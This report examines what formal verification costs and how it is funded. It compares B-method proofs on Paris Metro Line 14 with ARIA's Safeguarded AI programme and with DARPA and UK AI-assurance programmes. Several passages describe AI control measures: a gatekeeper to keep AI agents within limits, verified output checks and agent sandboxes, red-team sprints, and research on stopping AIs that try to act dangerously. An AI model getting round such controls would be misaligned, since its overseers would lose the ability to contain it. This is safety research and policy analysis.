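Proof took 27% of the labour. If Abrial's 4.6 person-months covered all the proof work, the entire development would have taken only 17 person-months. That is hard to believe, because the engineers prepared about 56,000 lines of B without the refinement tool, which would be nearly 160 lines per person per working day. They copied and adapted much of it, but they also had to hold meetings, inspect models and do the proofs.

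Abrial's method counts each finished proof once. It leaves out the time engineers spend trying to prove obligations that turn out to be false, correcting the model and proving it again. The actual proof effort was therefore probably several times 4.6 person-months at Roissy and several times seven person-months on Line 14. The 11 person-years for seL4 include all such work.

### Was it cheaper than ordinary software?

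Pelhate told safety engineers in 2001 that software developed in B cost about the same as software developed and tested in the usual way, but was higher quality. Essame and Dolle, who used B at Siemens for a line in New York, wrote in *B in Large-Scale Projects* that it was cheaper over the whole process, from specification to validation.

The customer and the supplier had both committed themselves to B, so they are not the best judges of this, and nobody else can check the claim without published totals. It is still plausible. GEC Alsthom told Craigen and his co-authors that checking safety-critical software cost one and a half times as much as designing it. On SACEM, testing individual modules took a fifth of the checking effort, and B developments can skip that testing. Pelhate also said that Matra used B in all its projects, even for parts unrelated to safety. The company would probably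 not have done that if B had made its software much more expensive.

RATP published one measured saving, though for a different technique. From 2010 it used its own tools to prove properties of software that suppliers had already finished. The first use on a project cost about as much as conventional checking, because RATP had to adapt the tools to the supplier's methods. Later changes were much cheaper to check, and replacing validation tests with proof cut total validation work by roughly a quarter.

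### The calendar, and who paid

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Work on SACEM begins in earnest, after several years of studies |
| 1988–89 | SACEM enters service, first at the old interval between trains, then at 2 minutes |
| 1989 | Alstom, RATP and SNCF start a project to develop tools for B and train engineers |
| 1993 | RATP begins funding Atelier B |
| 1995 | RATP requires Matra to use B for Line 14 |
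| 1998 | Line 14 opens |
| 2007 | The Roissy shuttle opens |

Line 14 took a little over three years from the decision to use B, somewhat less than seL4's four and a quarter years, but nine years counting from the first tool project. By 2021, according to Leuschel, about 30% of the world's radio-based train-control systems used B, and one Alstom product developed with it ran on more than 100 metro lines. CLEARSY, the company behind Atelier B, credits the line's continuing safety to software "initially developed" with the method in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024). That wording would also fit a later version of the code.

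Public money paid for most of this work. RATP, SNCF and INRETS supported the tool much as research funders would, while RATP paid Matra for Line 14 as a customer. Matra's successor, Siemens, then developed the refinement tools that made its later projects cheaper.

RATP could insist on B in 1995 because it was the customer. But by the early 2000s only two suppliers used the method, and European rules on fair competition for public contracts prevented RATP from requiring it. Its tenders instead asked for B or another method that the bidder could show was equally strong.

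### Why so little interactive proof?

Even if the real effort for Line 14 was ten times Abrial's figure, it would be about six person-years for 86,000 lines, far less per line than seL4 took.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of program. Line 14's safety software runs in a fixed, uninterruptible cycle every 350 milliseconds. B0 programs have no pointers and cannot create or delete objects as they run, whereas pointers and deletion gave rise to some of seL4's hardest invariants. Matra also did not use B for real-time behaviour or for the basic software underneath the application. The Line 14 proof therefore assumes that this basic software works correctly, and seL4 is software of that kind.

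The specification was also closer to the code. Roissy's abstract model had 39,000 lines and described, step by step, what the program should calculate. Proving that code follows such a description is easier than proving that it follows a short statement of what the whole system should achieve. The engineers added important safety properties to the model but relied on inspections to confirm that the rest of it matched the requirements. Proving that an entire train-control system is safe is a separate job, which took from November 2010 to December 2012 for New York's Line 7.

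The engineers wrote the program and its proof together, so they could choose a structure that the prover could handle. Line 14's model has 1,150 components of about 100 lines each, and the engineers could prove most of them separately. seL4 was too interconnected to divide this way.

Stable requirements also helped. RATP had requirements written specially for Line 14, and Lecomte says the project succeeded because people put a lot of energy into designing the whole system. That work does not appear in any count of proofs. Nobody changed the software once it was in service, so the proofs needed no maintenance, whereas the seL4 team kept changing its kernel and repairing the proof.

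Finally, Matra could start with a tool that others had spent years developing. This may have saved a lot of work, since SACEM's engineers had hardly any tools and spent 120,000 hours on formal methods. But they were also trying to prove a program that somebody else had already written, so it is unclear how much of any savings came from the tool and how much from designing the program for proof.

These advantages did not extend to interlockings, the equipment that prevents signals and points from sending two trains into conflict. RATP replaced its interlockings from 2001 and tried modelling their principles in B, but signalling engineers found the language too unfamiliar, and no supplier built interlockings with it. RATP chose a different language and an automatic proof technique instead.

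## How much is ARIA spending on Safeguarded AI, on what, and until when?

ARIA has budgeted £59m for Safeguarded AI, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. About a third of the money, £20m, is for building security software, proving properties of it and attacking it. ARIA had intended another £18m for a new machine-learning organisation, but in late 2025 it cancelled that award and moved the money to theory and tools. ARIA's programme pages don't break down the remaining £21m.

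### Where the money goes

ARIA splits the programme into numbered technical areas, which it renumbered in 2026. "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in a document from 2025 but applications in one from late 2026, so it is safer to refer to the areas by name.

| Part | What ARIA offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Grants to define languages for models, specifications and proofs | 22 projects, 15 still active in August 2026 |
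| Software tools | Grants to implement the languages and build interfaces for people | Fully funded by May 2026 |
| Social questions | Grants to study who should set acceptable risks, and how | Fully funded by May 2026 |
| Machine learning, first round | 3.5 months of proposal writing for up to five teams | A handful of teams took part |
| Machine learning, second round | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled, and the money moved to tooling |
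| Physical-world applications, first round | Grants to develop uses in particular industries | Nine teams, which may finish their projects |
| Physical-world applications, second round | Support for products in two to four industries | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | £20m for three to six teams and a red team | Eight projects, with no sums on the programme page |

The two published sums come to £38m, which leaves £21m of the £59m total. This assumes that the £20m comes out of that total, which is likely because ARIA still gives the total as £59m. It is unclear whether the total covers ARIA's own costs of running the programme.

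Tooling therefore has between £18m and £39m, or 31% to 66% of the programme's funding. In ARIA's current scheme, tooling includes the theory and the social questions. The true figure must be below £39m, because the £21m also covered the first rounds of machine learning and applications. The seL4 team spent about 44% of its proof effort on tools, so a large share for tooling is not unusual for a first attempt.

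### The plan until late 2025

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", published the programme's first thesis in February 2024 and became its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a plan to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits, with balancing an electricity grid and optimising clinical trials as examples. A later call from ARIA compared the arrangement to a secure production facility, where the most capable AI would stay inside and only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees would leave.

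Under the programme's plan, the theorists would define the languages, programmers would implement them, a machine-learning organisation would train AI to use them, and the application teams would try the result in real industries.

ARIA planned to tell the first theory applicants the outcome on 10 July 2024. It chose 22 projects, ranging from a University of York framework for modelling random systems to an independent researcher's work on the philosophy of category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. ARIA said their joint product should be a single document about as long as a dissertation.

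The schedule that ARIA published in June 2025 was tight even before anything changed. The theorists would hand over their document in September 2026, and the programmers would finish in August or September 2027. The application teams had to deliver products or pilots by the end of 2027, so they would have had at most four months with finished tools and done most of their work with unfinished ones. Matra, by contrast, began Line 14 with a proof tool that others had spent years developing.

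The £18m was the largest single award in the plan. ARIA wanted one British non-profit to do all of the machine learning, from early 2026 to the end of 2027. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, but they could set up a separate non-profit to do it. Applicants also had to show at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other funders, so the organisation would have started with at least £21.6m.

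To help applicants prepare, ARIA (2025) offered up to five teams the equivalent of one or two full-time people for three and a half months, or at most about three person-years of work on proposals in total. The full application allowed up to ten pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine about the organisation, covering its board, security, income and how to stop later owners from changing its mission. The £18m was therefore meant to create an institution as much as to pay for research.

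### Why ARIA changed course

Nobody received the £18m. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had surprised him in the same way. He now expected many of the capabilities the £18m was supposed to develop to "come online soon by default".

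When applications were about to close, Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of them. He told the agency's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping the selection immediately. They called the chief executive, who agreed. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that they could stop so late.

The technical argument for stopping is good, because a small non-profit had little to add by training its own models if general-purpose ones were going to learn to write specifications and proofs anyway. But that argument covers only ten of the 50 pages. Commercial progress does not produce a non-profit with strong protection for its models and a board bound to the public interest, and ARIA has not announced another way to create one.

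In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of physical-world applications, for a different reason. The original plan depended on the possibility that the most dangerous AI would not be openly available. Companies might then have been able to use it only through products with guarantees, and showing that such products worked would have helped make the case for this arrangement. But if anyone can use a similar model through an ordinary chat service, the guarantees protect only those who choose the safer product. ARIA concluded that the pace of AI progress had falsified its hypothesis, and added in its 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

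The nine teams from the first round could finish their work, and ARIA considered extensions for a few of them. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients. Under the old plan, the team could have competed to turn that work into a full product.

Dalrymple gave two reasons for turning to software and cybersecurity instead. The programme needed results sooner because AI was changing society sooner, and results come faster in information technology than in physical industries. He also wanted a toolkit that would let people closely oversee AI systems as they do long, complex research on their own. His leading idea at the time was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose equipment increasingly communicates over the internet rather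 than dedicated wires.

He then moved to a new role as technical adviser. His successor, Nora Ammann, had helped to run the programme since before it began, so the change of director probably didn't cause the programme's shift in focus. ARIA said that the change would not affect the tooling teams' contracts, funding or objectives. ARIA also has a new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, the American programme that put seL4 in a helicopter.

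### What the tooling money should produce

Ammann's May 2026 thesis gives the fullest account of the tools. Existing proof software was designed for people, who mostly work on one file at a time. ARIA wants a system in which many AI agents can work on the same body of proofs at once, each with its own copy.

The proposed system works like a database of theorems. An agent submits a theorem with a proof, and the database saves the theorem only if the proof passes a proof checker. Every theorem in the database is therefore true, provided that the checker is sound and the axioms are acceptable. Each addition requires checking only what is new. The database also records failed attempts so that other agents can avoid repeating them.

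If this works, it could also make proof maintenance easier. A database that records which proofs depend on which definitions can show what a change has broken, although a person or an AI system still has to repair it. On seL4, such repairs sometimes took a person-year or more.

The interfaces are for the people who decide what to prove. When AI writes the proofs and a small program checks them, most of the remaining risk lies in the specifications and assumptions. ARIA wants tools that show people unusual cases and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification. Such a tool might have shown that always returning 0, 0, 0 satisfies the first clause of the sorting specification.

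The theorists, who have the most ambitious job, are looking for one mathematical foundation that can describe software, physical processes, random events and neural networks, and can combine these different kinds of description. The thesis compares this, "in its most ambitious form", to the relational model of data that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis of most business databases. The first commercial database to use SQL, the language built on Codd's model, went on sale nine years later, in 1979. Safeguarded AI, by contrast, will last three and a half years, and its programmers were to have about one year between receiving the theory and finishing the software.

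By May 2026 the tooling part was fully funded, but the thesis does not say which teams received the extra £18m.

### The £20m cybersecurity call

ARIA published its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026, the same month as the new thesis. In the call, ARIA argues that formal methods have been "too slow, expensive, and expertise-intensive". Its first example is seL4, which it says took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. Both numbers are higher than those usually given for the original proof and kernel. Its second example is CompCert, the verified C compiler, at six person-years, twice the figure Fisher and her co-authors gave in 2017.

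AI is supposed to remove this obstacle, and ARIA said applicants who planned to write proofs mostly by hand were "unlikely to be competitive". The £20m is therefore a test of whether AI makes proof cheap enough, and would be a poor way to buy verified software if it doesn't.

| Terms of the call | Building teams | Red team |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Money | About £2.5m to £3.5m each | About £2m to £3m |
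| Period | 10 to 15 months | About 15 months |
| Contract | Research grant or contract | Commercial service contract |

A building team typically has two to four people and can spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint. For the first six weeks, the team writes software and proves that it has certain security properties. The red team, which could watch the work, then spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the building team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Targets can build on one another, so a large system doesn't have to fit into a single sprint.

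The attackers in HACMS had six weeks with each vehicle. Safeguarded AI's attackers have one week, but they can study the software and its proofs for six weeks before they start. They will probably also use AI to search for weaknesses, since ARIA rules out red teams that don't use it.

The call describes six possible targets in detail, including a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to control computers remotely. The smallest version would cover the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in. A team would have to prove that no message, however malformed, can corrupt the server's memory or let someone skip a login step. A more ambitious version would also cover the code for handling simultaneous connections, and the most ambitious would completely replace existing servers. Even the smallest version would be useful, because a single bug in this code can give an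 attacker full control of millions of machines.

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay written for the programme, asks whether AI and proof tools are ready for an effort on the scale of the work to prevent the millennium bug. ARIA argues for trying because attackers are improving quickly, and cites an Anthropic AI model that found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. ARIA also thinks defenders could win in the end. An attacker who can only send data over a network has to find an input that makes the software do something its designers did not intend. If the designers have specified everything the software may do, and proved that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

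The argument is sound for attacks of this kind, as long as the specification is right and the hardware works correctly. It does not apply to attackers who trick an employee, exploit a badly configured system or tamper with a supplier's product, and ARIA explicitly excludes them. ARIA cites industry reports to estimate that 30% to 40% of losses come from attacks that proof could stop. With global losses of several trillion pounds a year, it concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds annually. That figure measures the size of the problem rather than the value the programme will deliver, since gaining the full amount would require the world to replace most of its vulnerable software with verified versions. ARIA seems aware of this, since it judges teams on their plans for getting people to use the software as well as on their proofs.

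### Eight projects, but how much money?

Applications closed on 1 July 2026, and the first projects were due to start on 1 September. In October ARIA said it was funding eight cybersecurity projects. Its programme page describes them briefly, mentioning work to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android devices, but does not name the teams or list their awards.

Eight teams is more than the three to six that ARIA had expected, and the numbers are hard to reconcile with £20m. It is also unclear whether the eight include the red team.

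| | If the eight include the red team | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Building teams | 7 | 8 |
| Cost at the advertised rates | £19.5m to £27.5m | £22m to £31m |
| Average per building team if the total is £20m | £2.4m to £2.6m | £2.1m to £2.3m |

The first round would therefore use up the whole £20m even at roughly the lowest advertised rates. Yet ARIA opened a second round on 4 September, with a deadline of 31 October and decisions due on 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice to applicants, *ARIA*. ARIA still advertised the rolling call as £20m for three to six teams. Either it made smaller awards than planned, or it has found more money, perhaps from the cancelled second round of physical-world applications. The call also allows ARIA to give extra funding to teams whose software is ready for wider use.

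ARIA expected the red team to work with three to five building teams at a time. With seven or eight, it will need a larger budget or have less time for each.

Later applicants also have less time, because all the cybersecurity projects must end by 30 November 2027. A team that ARIA chose on 30 November 2026 could sign a contract within four weeks and have about 11 months. If the next round came three months later, its winners would have about eight months, less than the advertised minimum of ten. ARIA plans further quarterly rounds but warns that it may pause the call, close it early or make no awards in a given round. Extending the programme would give later teams more time, but the call also mentions a maximum project length of three years, and the seL4 team needed four and a quarter.

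### From AI controllers to verified software

Both the programme's budget and its subject have changed. In 2024 the main aim was to guarantee how an AI system would behave in the world, for example that a controller would keep a power grid stable. The nine application teams still had that aim in April 2025, when the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described their work as developing quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems. In 2026 most of the new money for applications goes to proofs about ordinary software, which AI helps to write.

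Two of the six example targets concern AI systems. One is a set of checks that every message or command from an AI model must pass before it leaves the system. The team would prove that no output can avoid the checks, but not that the checks recognise harmful output. The other is an environment for AI agents in which each agent can use only the files, tools and network connections it has explicit permission for. The proof would show that even an agent under an attacker's control can't exceed its permissions, but not that the agent behaves well. seL4 already controls access in much the same way, and ARIA suggests building on it.

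Both would be valuable, and both are much closer to the seL4 proof than to the original gatekeeper. They treat the AI model as an untrusted program and prove properties of the software around it. This makes the programme easier to compare with seL4 and the B-method, and more likely to produce something that works by the end of 2027. It also means that success in cybersecurity would be little evidence of whether the 2024 plan was feasible.

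ARIA's new thesis keeps the earlier goal of verifying systems such as power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, and the theorists are still working on ways to describe them. But cybersecurity now comes first, and these systems are to follow only "as the underlying tooling and capabilities mature". Ammann leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. Even if she opened one in January, any teams it funded would probably have well under a year before the programme ended.

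### Who carries on after 2027?

According to its thesis, ARIA expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends. The thesis describes three ways this could happen. The cybersecurity teams could produce software that people use. Researchers and companies could build on the tools, which are open-source or permissively licensed by default. And working examples could persuade engineers, regulators and standards bodies that such guarantees are possible.

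Dalrymple suggested that AI companies would also have a reason to help. They need difficult tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is harder to game than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. If companies trained their models with ARIA's tools, the next models would use those tools better, making the tools more useful to everyone else. This is plausible, but companies can get the same kind of feedback from Lean or Isabelle, so ARIA's toolkit would have to offer something those systems lack.

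The terms of the cybersecurity call are meant to get good software used. Teams own what they build but must publish their specifications and proofs. If they have taken no steps to sell or deploy the software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or make them release the code. ARIA also plans to introduce teams to operators of critical infrastructure. It can recommend verified software to a power company but can't make the company buy it, so it has less power than RATP had in the 1990s, when RATP could require Line 14's supplier to use the B-method.

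It is also unclear who will maintain the toolkit. Under the June 2025 plan, the programmers would have handed their code to the £18m machine-learning organisation when they finished in August or September 2027, and that organisation was supposed to find long-term funding from other sources. When ARIA cancelled the organisation's award, the toolkit lost its planned maintainer. The 2026 thesis lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors among the matters still being worked out. The programmers' last original deadline is only about three months before the programme ends.

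## What other public money pays for verifying AI?

Besides Safeguarded AI's £59m, published figures show about £81m of public money for proving how AI systems behave. All of that £81m comes from DARPA, and more than half was for vehicles and aircraft in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT's release. Adding proof tools and wider AI safety research brings the total to about £134m. Both totals are probably too low, because five of the ten programmes have no confirmed budget.

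### Ten programmes in three groups

The table sorts programmes by what the funder wants teams to prove. In "AI systems" programmes, the guarantee has to be about how an AI system behaves. "Proof tools" programmes use AI or other automation to make it easier to prove things about ordinary software or mathematics. "Wider safety" programmes don't require proofs. Each programme appears once, under its main aim.

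| Group | Funder and programme | Published sum | Start | End | What is to be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | DARPA, Assured Autonomy | $58.8m for 2018–20 | 2017 | Unconfirmed | Vehicles with learned components stay safe |
| AI systems | DARPA, ANSR | $46.6m for 2023–26 | Fiscal year 2023 | Probably 2026 | AI that combines learning and logic is robust |
| AI systems | DARPA, AI Quantified | $3.7m in one contract | January 2025 | January 2028 | How well a model will do on untested problems |
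| AI systems | DARPA, CLARA | Unconfirmed | 2026 | Unconfirmed | An AI system's conclusions follow from approved rules |
| Proof tools | DARPA, PROVERS | $6m in one contract | Announced March 2023 | 42 months after work starts | Software lacks certain kinds of defect |
| Proof tools | DARPA, expMath | Unconfirmed | January 2026 | December 2028 | Theorems in research mathematics |
| Wider safety | UK AI Security Institute and others, Alignment Project | Over £27m, part of it private | 2025 | Unconfirmed | Nothing in particular |
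| Wider safety | UK AI Security Institute, Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £4m | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing in particular |
| Wider safety | DARPA, GARD | $23.3m for 2019–20 | Fiscal year 2019 | Unconfirmed | Some robustness properties |
| Wider safety | DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, AI Forge | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Nothing in particular |

(The start dates for AI Quantified and expMath are the ones DARPA gave applicants for budgeting.)

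The larger American sums come from budget documents, which list funding by year. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) covers Assured Autonomy, and its *Defense Research Sciences* covers GARD, a programme to protect machine learning from deliberate deception. Both documents list the 2020 figure as a request, so DARPA may have spent more or less. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) reproduces the budget for ANSR, which builds AI that combines neural networks with logical reasoning.

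Some programmes are hard to classify. ANSR pays for new AI algorithms as well as for assurance about them, so counting all of its money under "AI systems" overstates the spending on assurance. GARD stands for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, but most of its planned work was building defences and testing them against attacks. DARPA's description of PROVERS covers proof tools in general and doesn't depend on AI.

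The table also leaves out much of DARPA's work on formal methods. Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, gives a timeline of about ten programmes since 2011 that try to make software harder to attack, including HACMS (Fisher 2025). SafeDocs, one of these, had a budget of $25m over 2019 and 2020, partly for verified programs that read complicated file formats. That work is useful, but it isn't about AI or general proof tools.

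### Vehicles that keep learning

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme paid for guarantees about machines whose behaviour depends partly on training data. Ordinary safety standards assume that a system stops learning once it is in service, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* gives as a reason for needing a new approach. DARPA held a meeting for potential applicants in 2017 (Route Fifty, *Self-improvement for autonomous systems*, 2017).

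Suppose engineers prove that a vehicle will always stop in time if its neural network detects every obstacle at 50 metres. The network may do this in sunshine, the condition it was trained in, but fail in fog. The proof would still be valid, but it would not guarantee that the vehicle stops in time, because its assumption would be false.

DARPA's solution was "continual assurance". SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy*, one team's project page, describes this as a provisional guarantee of safety and functional correctness at design time, which the system monitors and updates as it operates. In the example, a monitor would notice that the camera images no longer resemble the training data, and the vehicle could slow down. DARPA's plan for 2020 included monitors of this kind and methods to verify larger systems.

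According to ExecutiveBiz, the teams tested their first tools on a Boeing flight simulator and test aircraft, an autonomous military vehicle built by Polaris, and an undersea vehicle that monitors its own condition and picks a safe course of action. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, called this significant progress but said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The programme planned to produce publicly available tools, which the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* says would fit into existing design software.

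These tests show that the tools could work on real vehicles, but they are weaker evidence than the seL4 proof, which covers everything the kernel's C code can do. A monitor also has to recognise unfamiliar conditions correctly, and proving that it always does so may be as hard as the original problem.

DARPA (2020) wrote that machine learning lacked the mathematical framework needed for guarantees of correctness. Four years later, when it launched AI Quantified, it wrote that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". The two statements are about different things, since one can guarantee that a vehicle stays safe without a theory of everything its neural network can do. But they suggest that $59m and several years of work on vehicles did not produce a general method that DARPA could apply to language models.

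### Predicting how a model will perform

AI Quantified (AIQ) is the DARPA programme that most directly concerns guarantees about modern AI. Its web page, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, compares today's AI tests to quizzes for people and points out that rewording a question may change a model's answer. DARPA wants a mathematical way to determine when a test result will carry over to questions the model hasn't been tested on.

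DARPA's original call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the work between teams of mathematicians, who derive results about how models generalise and write software to demonstrate them, and teams of evaluators, who then check those results on a larger scale. No organisation can do both jobs, which makes it harder for teams to evaluate their own results.

The call also divides the problem into three levels:

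- For a specific problem, teams have to predict a model's test result from other results, to within 5% of the actual value.
- For a class of problems, they have to predict how a model responds across a whole ability or subject area.
- For a "natural class", they have to predict which model will do best, for example whether Llama or Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning.

One of the methods that DARPA suggests uses Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. If a network gives input x a score f(x), the limit is a number L such that, for any two inputs:

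|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Suppose the network accepts an input when its score is above 0, and a test gives f(x) = 2. If L is 10, the score can't fall to 0 within a distance of 0.2 from the tested input, so the network accepts every input in that region. But for a large network, the lowest L anyone can prove may be very large. If L were 10 million, the same test would only cover inputs within a distance of 0.0000002.

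AIQ's target for a specific problem is also much less strict than functional correctness. If a method predicts that a model will answer 90% of questions correctly and the model gets 87%, the prediction is close enough, even though the model is wrong 13% of the time. A good forecast would help a buyer decide whether to use the model, but it would not rule out any particular error.

The programme has two 18-month phases, each ending with an evaluation. In the first phase, teams work on specific problems and classes of problems. In the second, they work on combinations of classes and on the design of the models themselves. With a start in January 2025, the first evaluation would have come in mid-2026. The call dates from June 2024 and names open models of that time, such as Phi-2 and Stable Diffusion. Methods that work on those models may not work on the much larger ones that companies sell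 now.

The contract in the table is for evaluation. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) says the company received $3.7m to lead the programme's testing and build MAGNET, a framework for that testing. The $3.7m does not include the mathematicians' awards.

### Tools for programmers and mathematicians

Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) deals with two problems that made seL4 expensive: few people can write the proofs, and they need repair whenever the code changes. DARPA (2023) said in its launch notice that new tools would guide ordinary software engineers towards designs that are easy to prove, and would also reduce the work of repairing proofs.

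ExecutiveGov reported that DARPA's PROVERS programme would last 42 months in three phases. DARPA pairs teams with each other, and the second phase uses a platform that may be classified, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). If it is classified, the paired teams need security clearances before DARPA makes an award. Using such a platform probably makes the tests more realistic, but some of the results may stay secret.

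BAE Systems (2024) announced a $6m contract for its part of the programme. Another team, at Carnegie Mellon University, aims to let people who aren't experts prove their own code correct (Carnegie Mellon University, *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software*). Six million dollars for one team suggests that the whole programme costs several times as much.

Exponentiating Mathematics, or expMath, is about research mathematics, but it is relevant to software because large proofs have the same structure in both fields. To prove a theorem, a mathematician first looks for lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it. The people who verified seL4 did much the same on a huge scale when they looked for its invariants.

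DARPA's *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025) calls for an AI collaborator that can break a theorem into useful lemmas and translate between ordinary mathematical language and the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. Translation is important for software too, because engineers usually receive requirements in ordinary language and have to turn them into a specification.

DARPA suggests testing such a system by removing a lemma from a published paper. The AI has to work out the missing lemma, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in ordinary language. The evaluators must make sure some of the lemmas were not in the AI's training data, since otherwise it might remember the answer. The material ranges from introductory graduate textbooks to research papers.

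By the end of DARPA's programme, teams should succeed on 90% of the problems and take a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need by hand. A lemma that takes a student two 40-hour weeks would have to take the AI 48 minutes. The programme runs for a single 36-month period, with an evaluation every six months. This schedule makes sense while AI is changing so quickly, because DARPA can find out within months if commercial models have already met its target. ARIA discovered this about its own machine-learning plan only when applications were about to close.

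Even if a system met both targets, it might be less useful for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians choose lemmas that people can understand and reuse, while a proof about a kernel needs thousands of facts about particular pieces of code. DARPA mentions software requirements only as one of several possible benefits.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. It was worth over £15m at its launch in July 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 it had grown to over £27m, for about 60 projects in eight countries.

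Grants range from £50,000 to £1m, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. The average is about £450,000, enough for roughly three or four person-years at British university rates. Some teams can also get computing resources, and DIGIT reported that up to £5m of cloud credits were available. It is unclear whether the £27m includes these credits.

*The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's call for applications, has two priority questions: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design systems that don't try in the first place. A mathematical proof could contribute to either, but so could an experiment or a better training method. The institute welcomes researchers from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, so proofs are probably a small part of the work.

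Some of the money is private, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the fund, as do philanthropic organisations including Schmidt Sciences and Renaissance Philanthropy. The government did not say how much they gave, so public bodies contributed at most £21.4m.

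The UK AI Security Institute's other grants have even less to do with proof. *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4m in total, for protecting critical infrastructure and social systems from the effects of AI.

### Cuts and new calls in 2026

The British government said in February 2026 that the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer. The institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

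In the United States, the budget for DARPA's ANSR programme fell from $19m in fiscal year 2025 to $4m in 2026. Forecast International attributes this to a reorganisation of the budget and, probably, to the programme being nearly finished. The fall is therefore weak evidence that DARPA has lost interest in the subject.

DARPA also opened a new programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). At an information session in February, Grosof (2026) described its purpose as finding new foundations for AI that can provide high assurance. Proposals were due on 17 April. Possible uses include military planning, supply chains and decisions about patients with several illnesses, according to *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

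DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) defines assurance in terms of automated logical proofs that people can understand, built from vetted pieces of logic. In a medical system, for example, a neural network might estimate that a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, and approved rules would then determine the treatment. A proof could show that the recommendation follows from the rules and the estimate, but not that the estimate is right. The approach is most useful when most of the risk lies in the rule-based treatment decision, for example because two drugs are dangerous together.

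DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which covers the interpretability, control and robustness of AI, according to SamSearch's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Program to Enhance National Security*. A general call for proposals from one DARPA office in 2026 also lists "assured" AI among the office's main interests.

The Pentagon is trying to get more use out of formal methods it has already paid for. Shull (2026) describes a draft strategy for this and says DARPA's work has led to over 20 successful transfers to military procurement programmes. One of the strategy's aims is to set out what prices, benefits and deliverables the department should expect. So after some fifteen years of DARPA programmes, even a very large buyer of verified software has no settled idea of what it should cost.

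### Adding up the money

DARPA reports in dollars and the British funders in pounds. In 2025, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* converted Safeguarded AI's £59m to $79m, about $1.34 to the pound. The totals below use that rate and don't adjust older sums for inflation.

| Group | Published sums | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | $109.1m | £81.4m |
| Proof tools | $6m | £4.5m |
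| Wider safety | $23.3m and £31m | £48.4m |
| All three | | £134.3m |

The low total is therefore £81m and the high total £134m. Without OpenAI's contribution, the high total falls to £129m, and it would fall further without the other private money in the Alignment Project. ARIA also helps to fund that project. If its contribution came from the Safeguarded AI budget, adding £59m to the high total would count some money twice. The totals already include shares of known budgets, such as the 5.4 million that SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* lists for its work on ANSR.

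The missing budgets probably affect the total more than the overlaps do. Assured Autonomy averaged about $20m a year over the three years with published figures, and ANSR averaged about $12m a year over four. If AIQ, PROVERS and expMath each cost $12m to $20m a year for their planned lengths, they would total $114m to $190m, compared with the $9.7m in the table. The low total would then be about £105m to £125m, and the high total £210m to £270m. This is a guess based on two programmes, and expMath could be cheaper because it needs no vehicles or aircraft.

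Neither total includes the National Science Foundation's own programmes, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and Formal Methods in the Field, or European Union projects on trustworthy AI. The totals include other countries' money only through the Alignment Project, which has support from Canada's AI safety institute and the Australian industry department.

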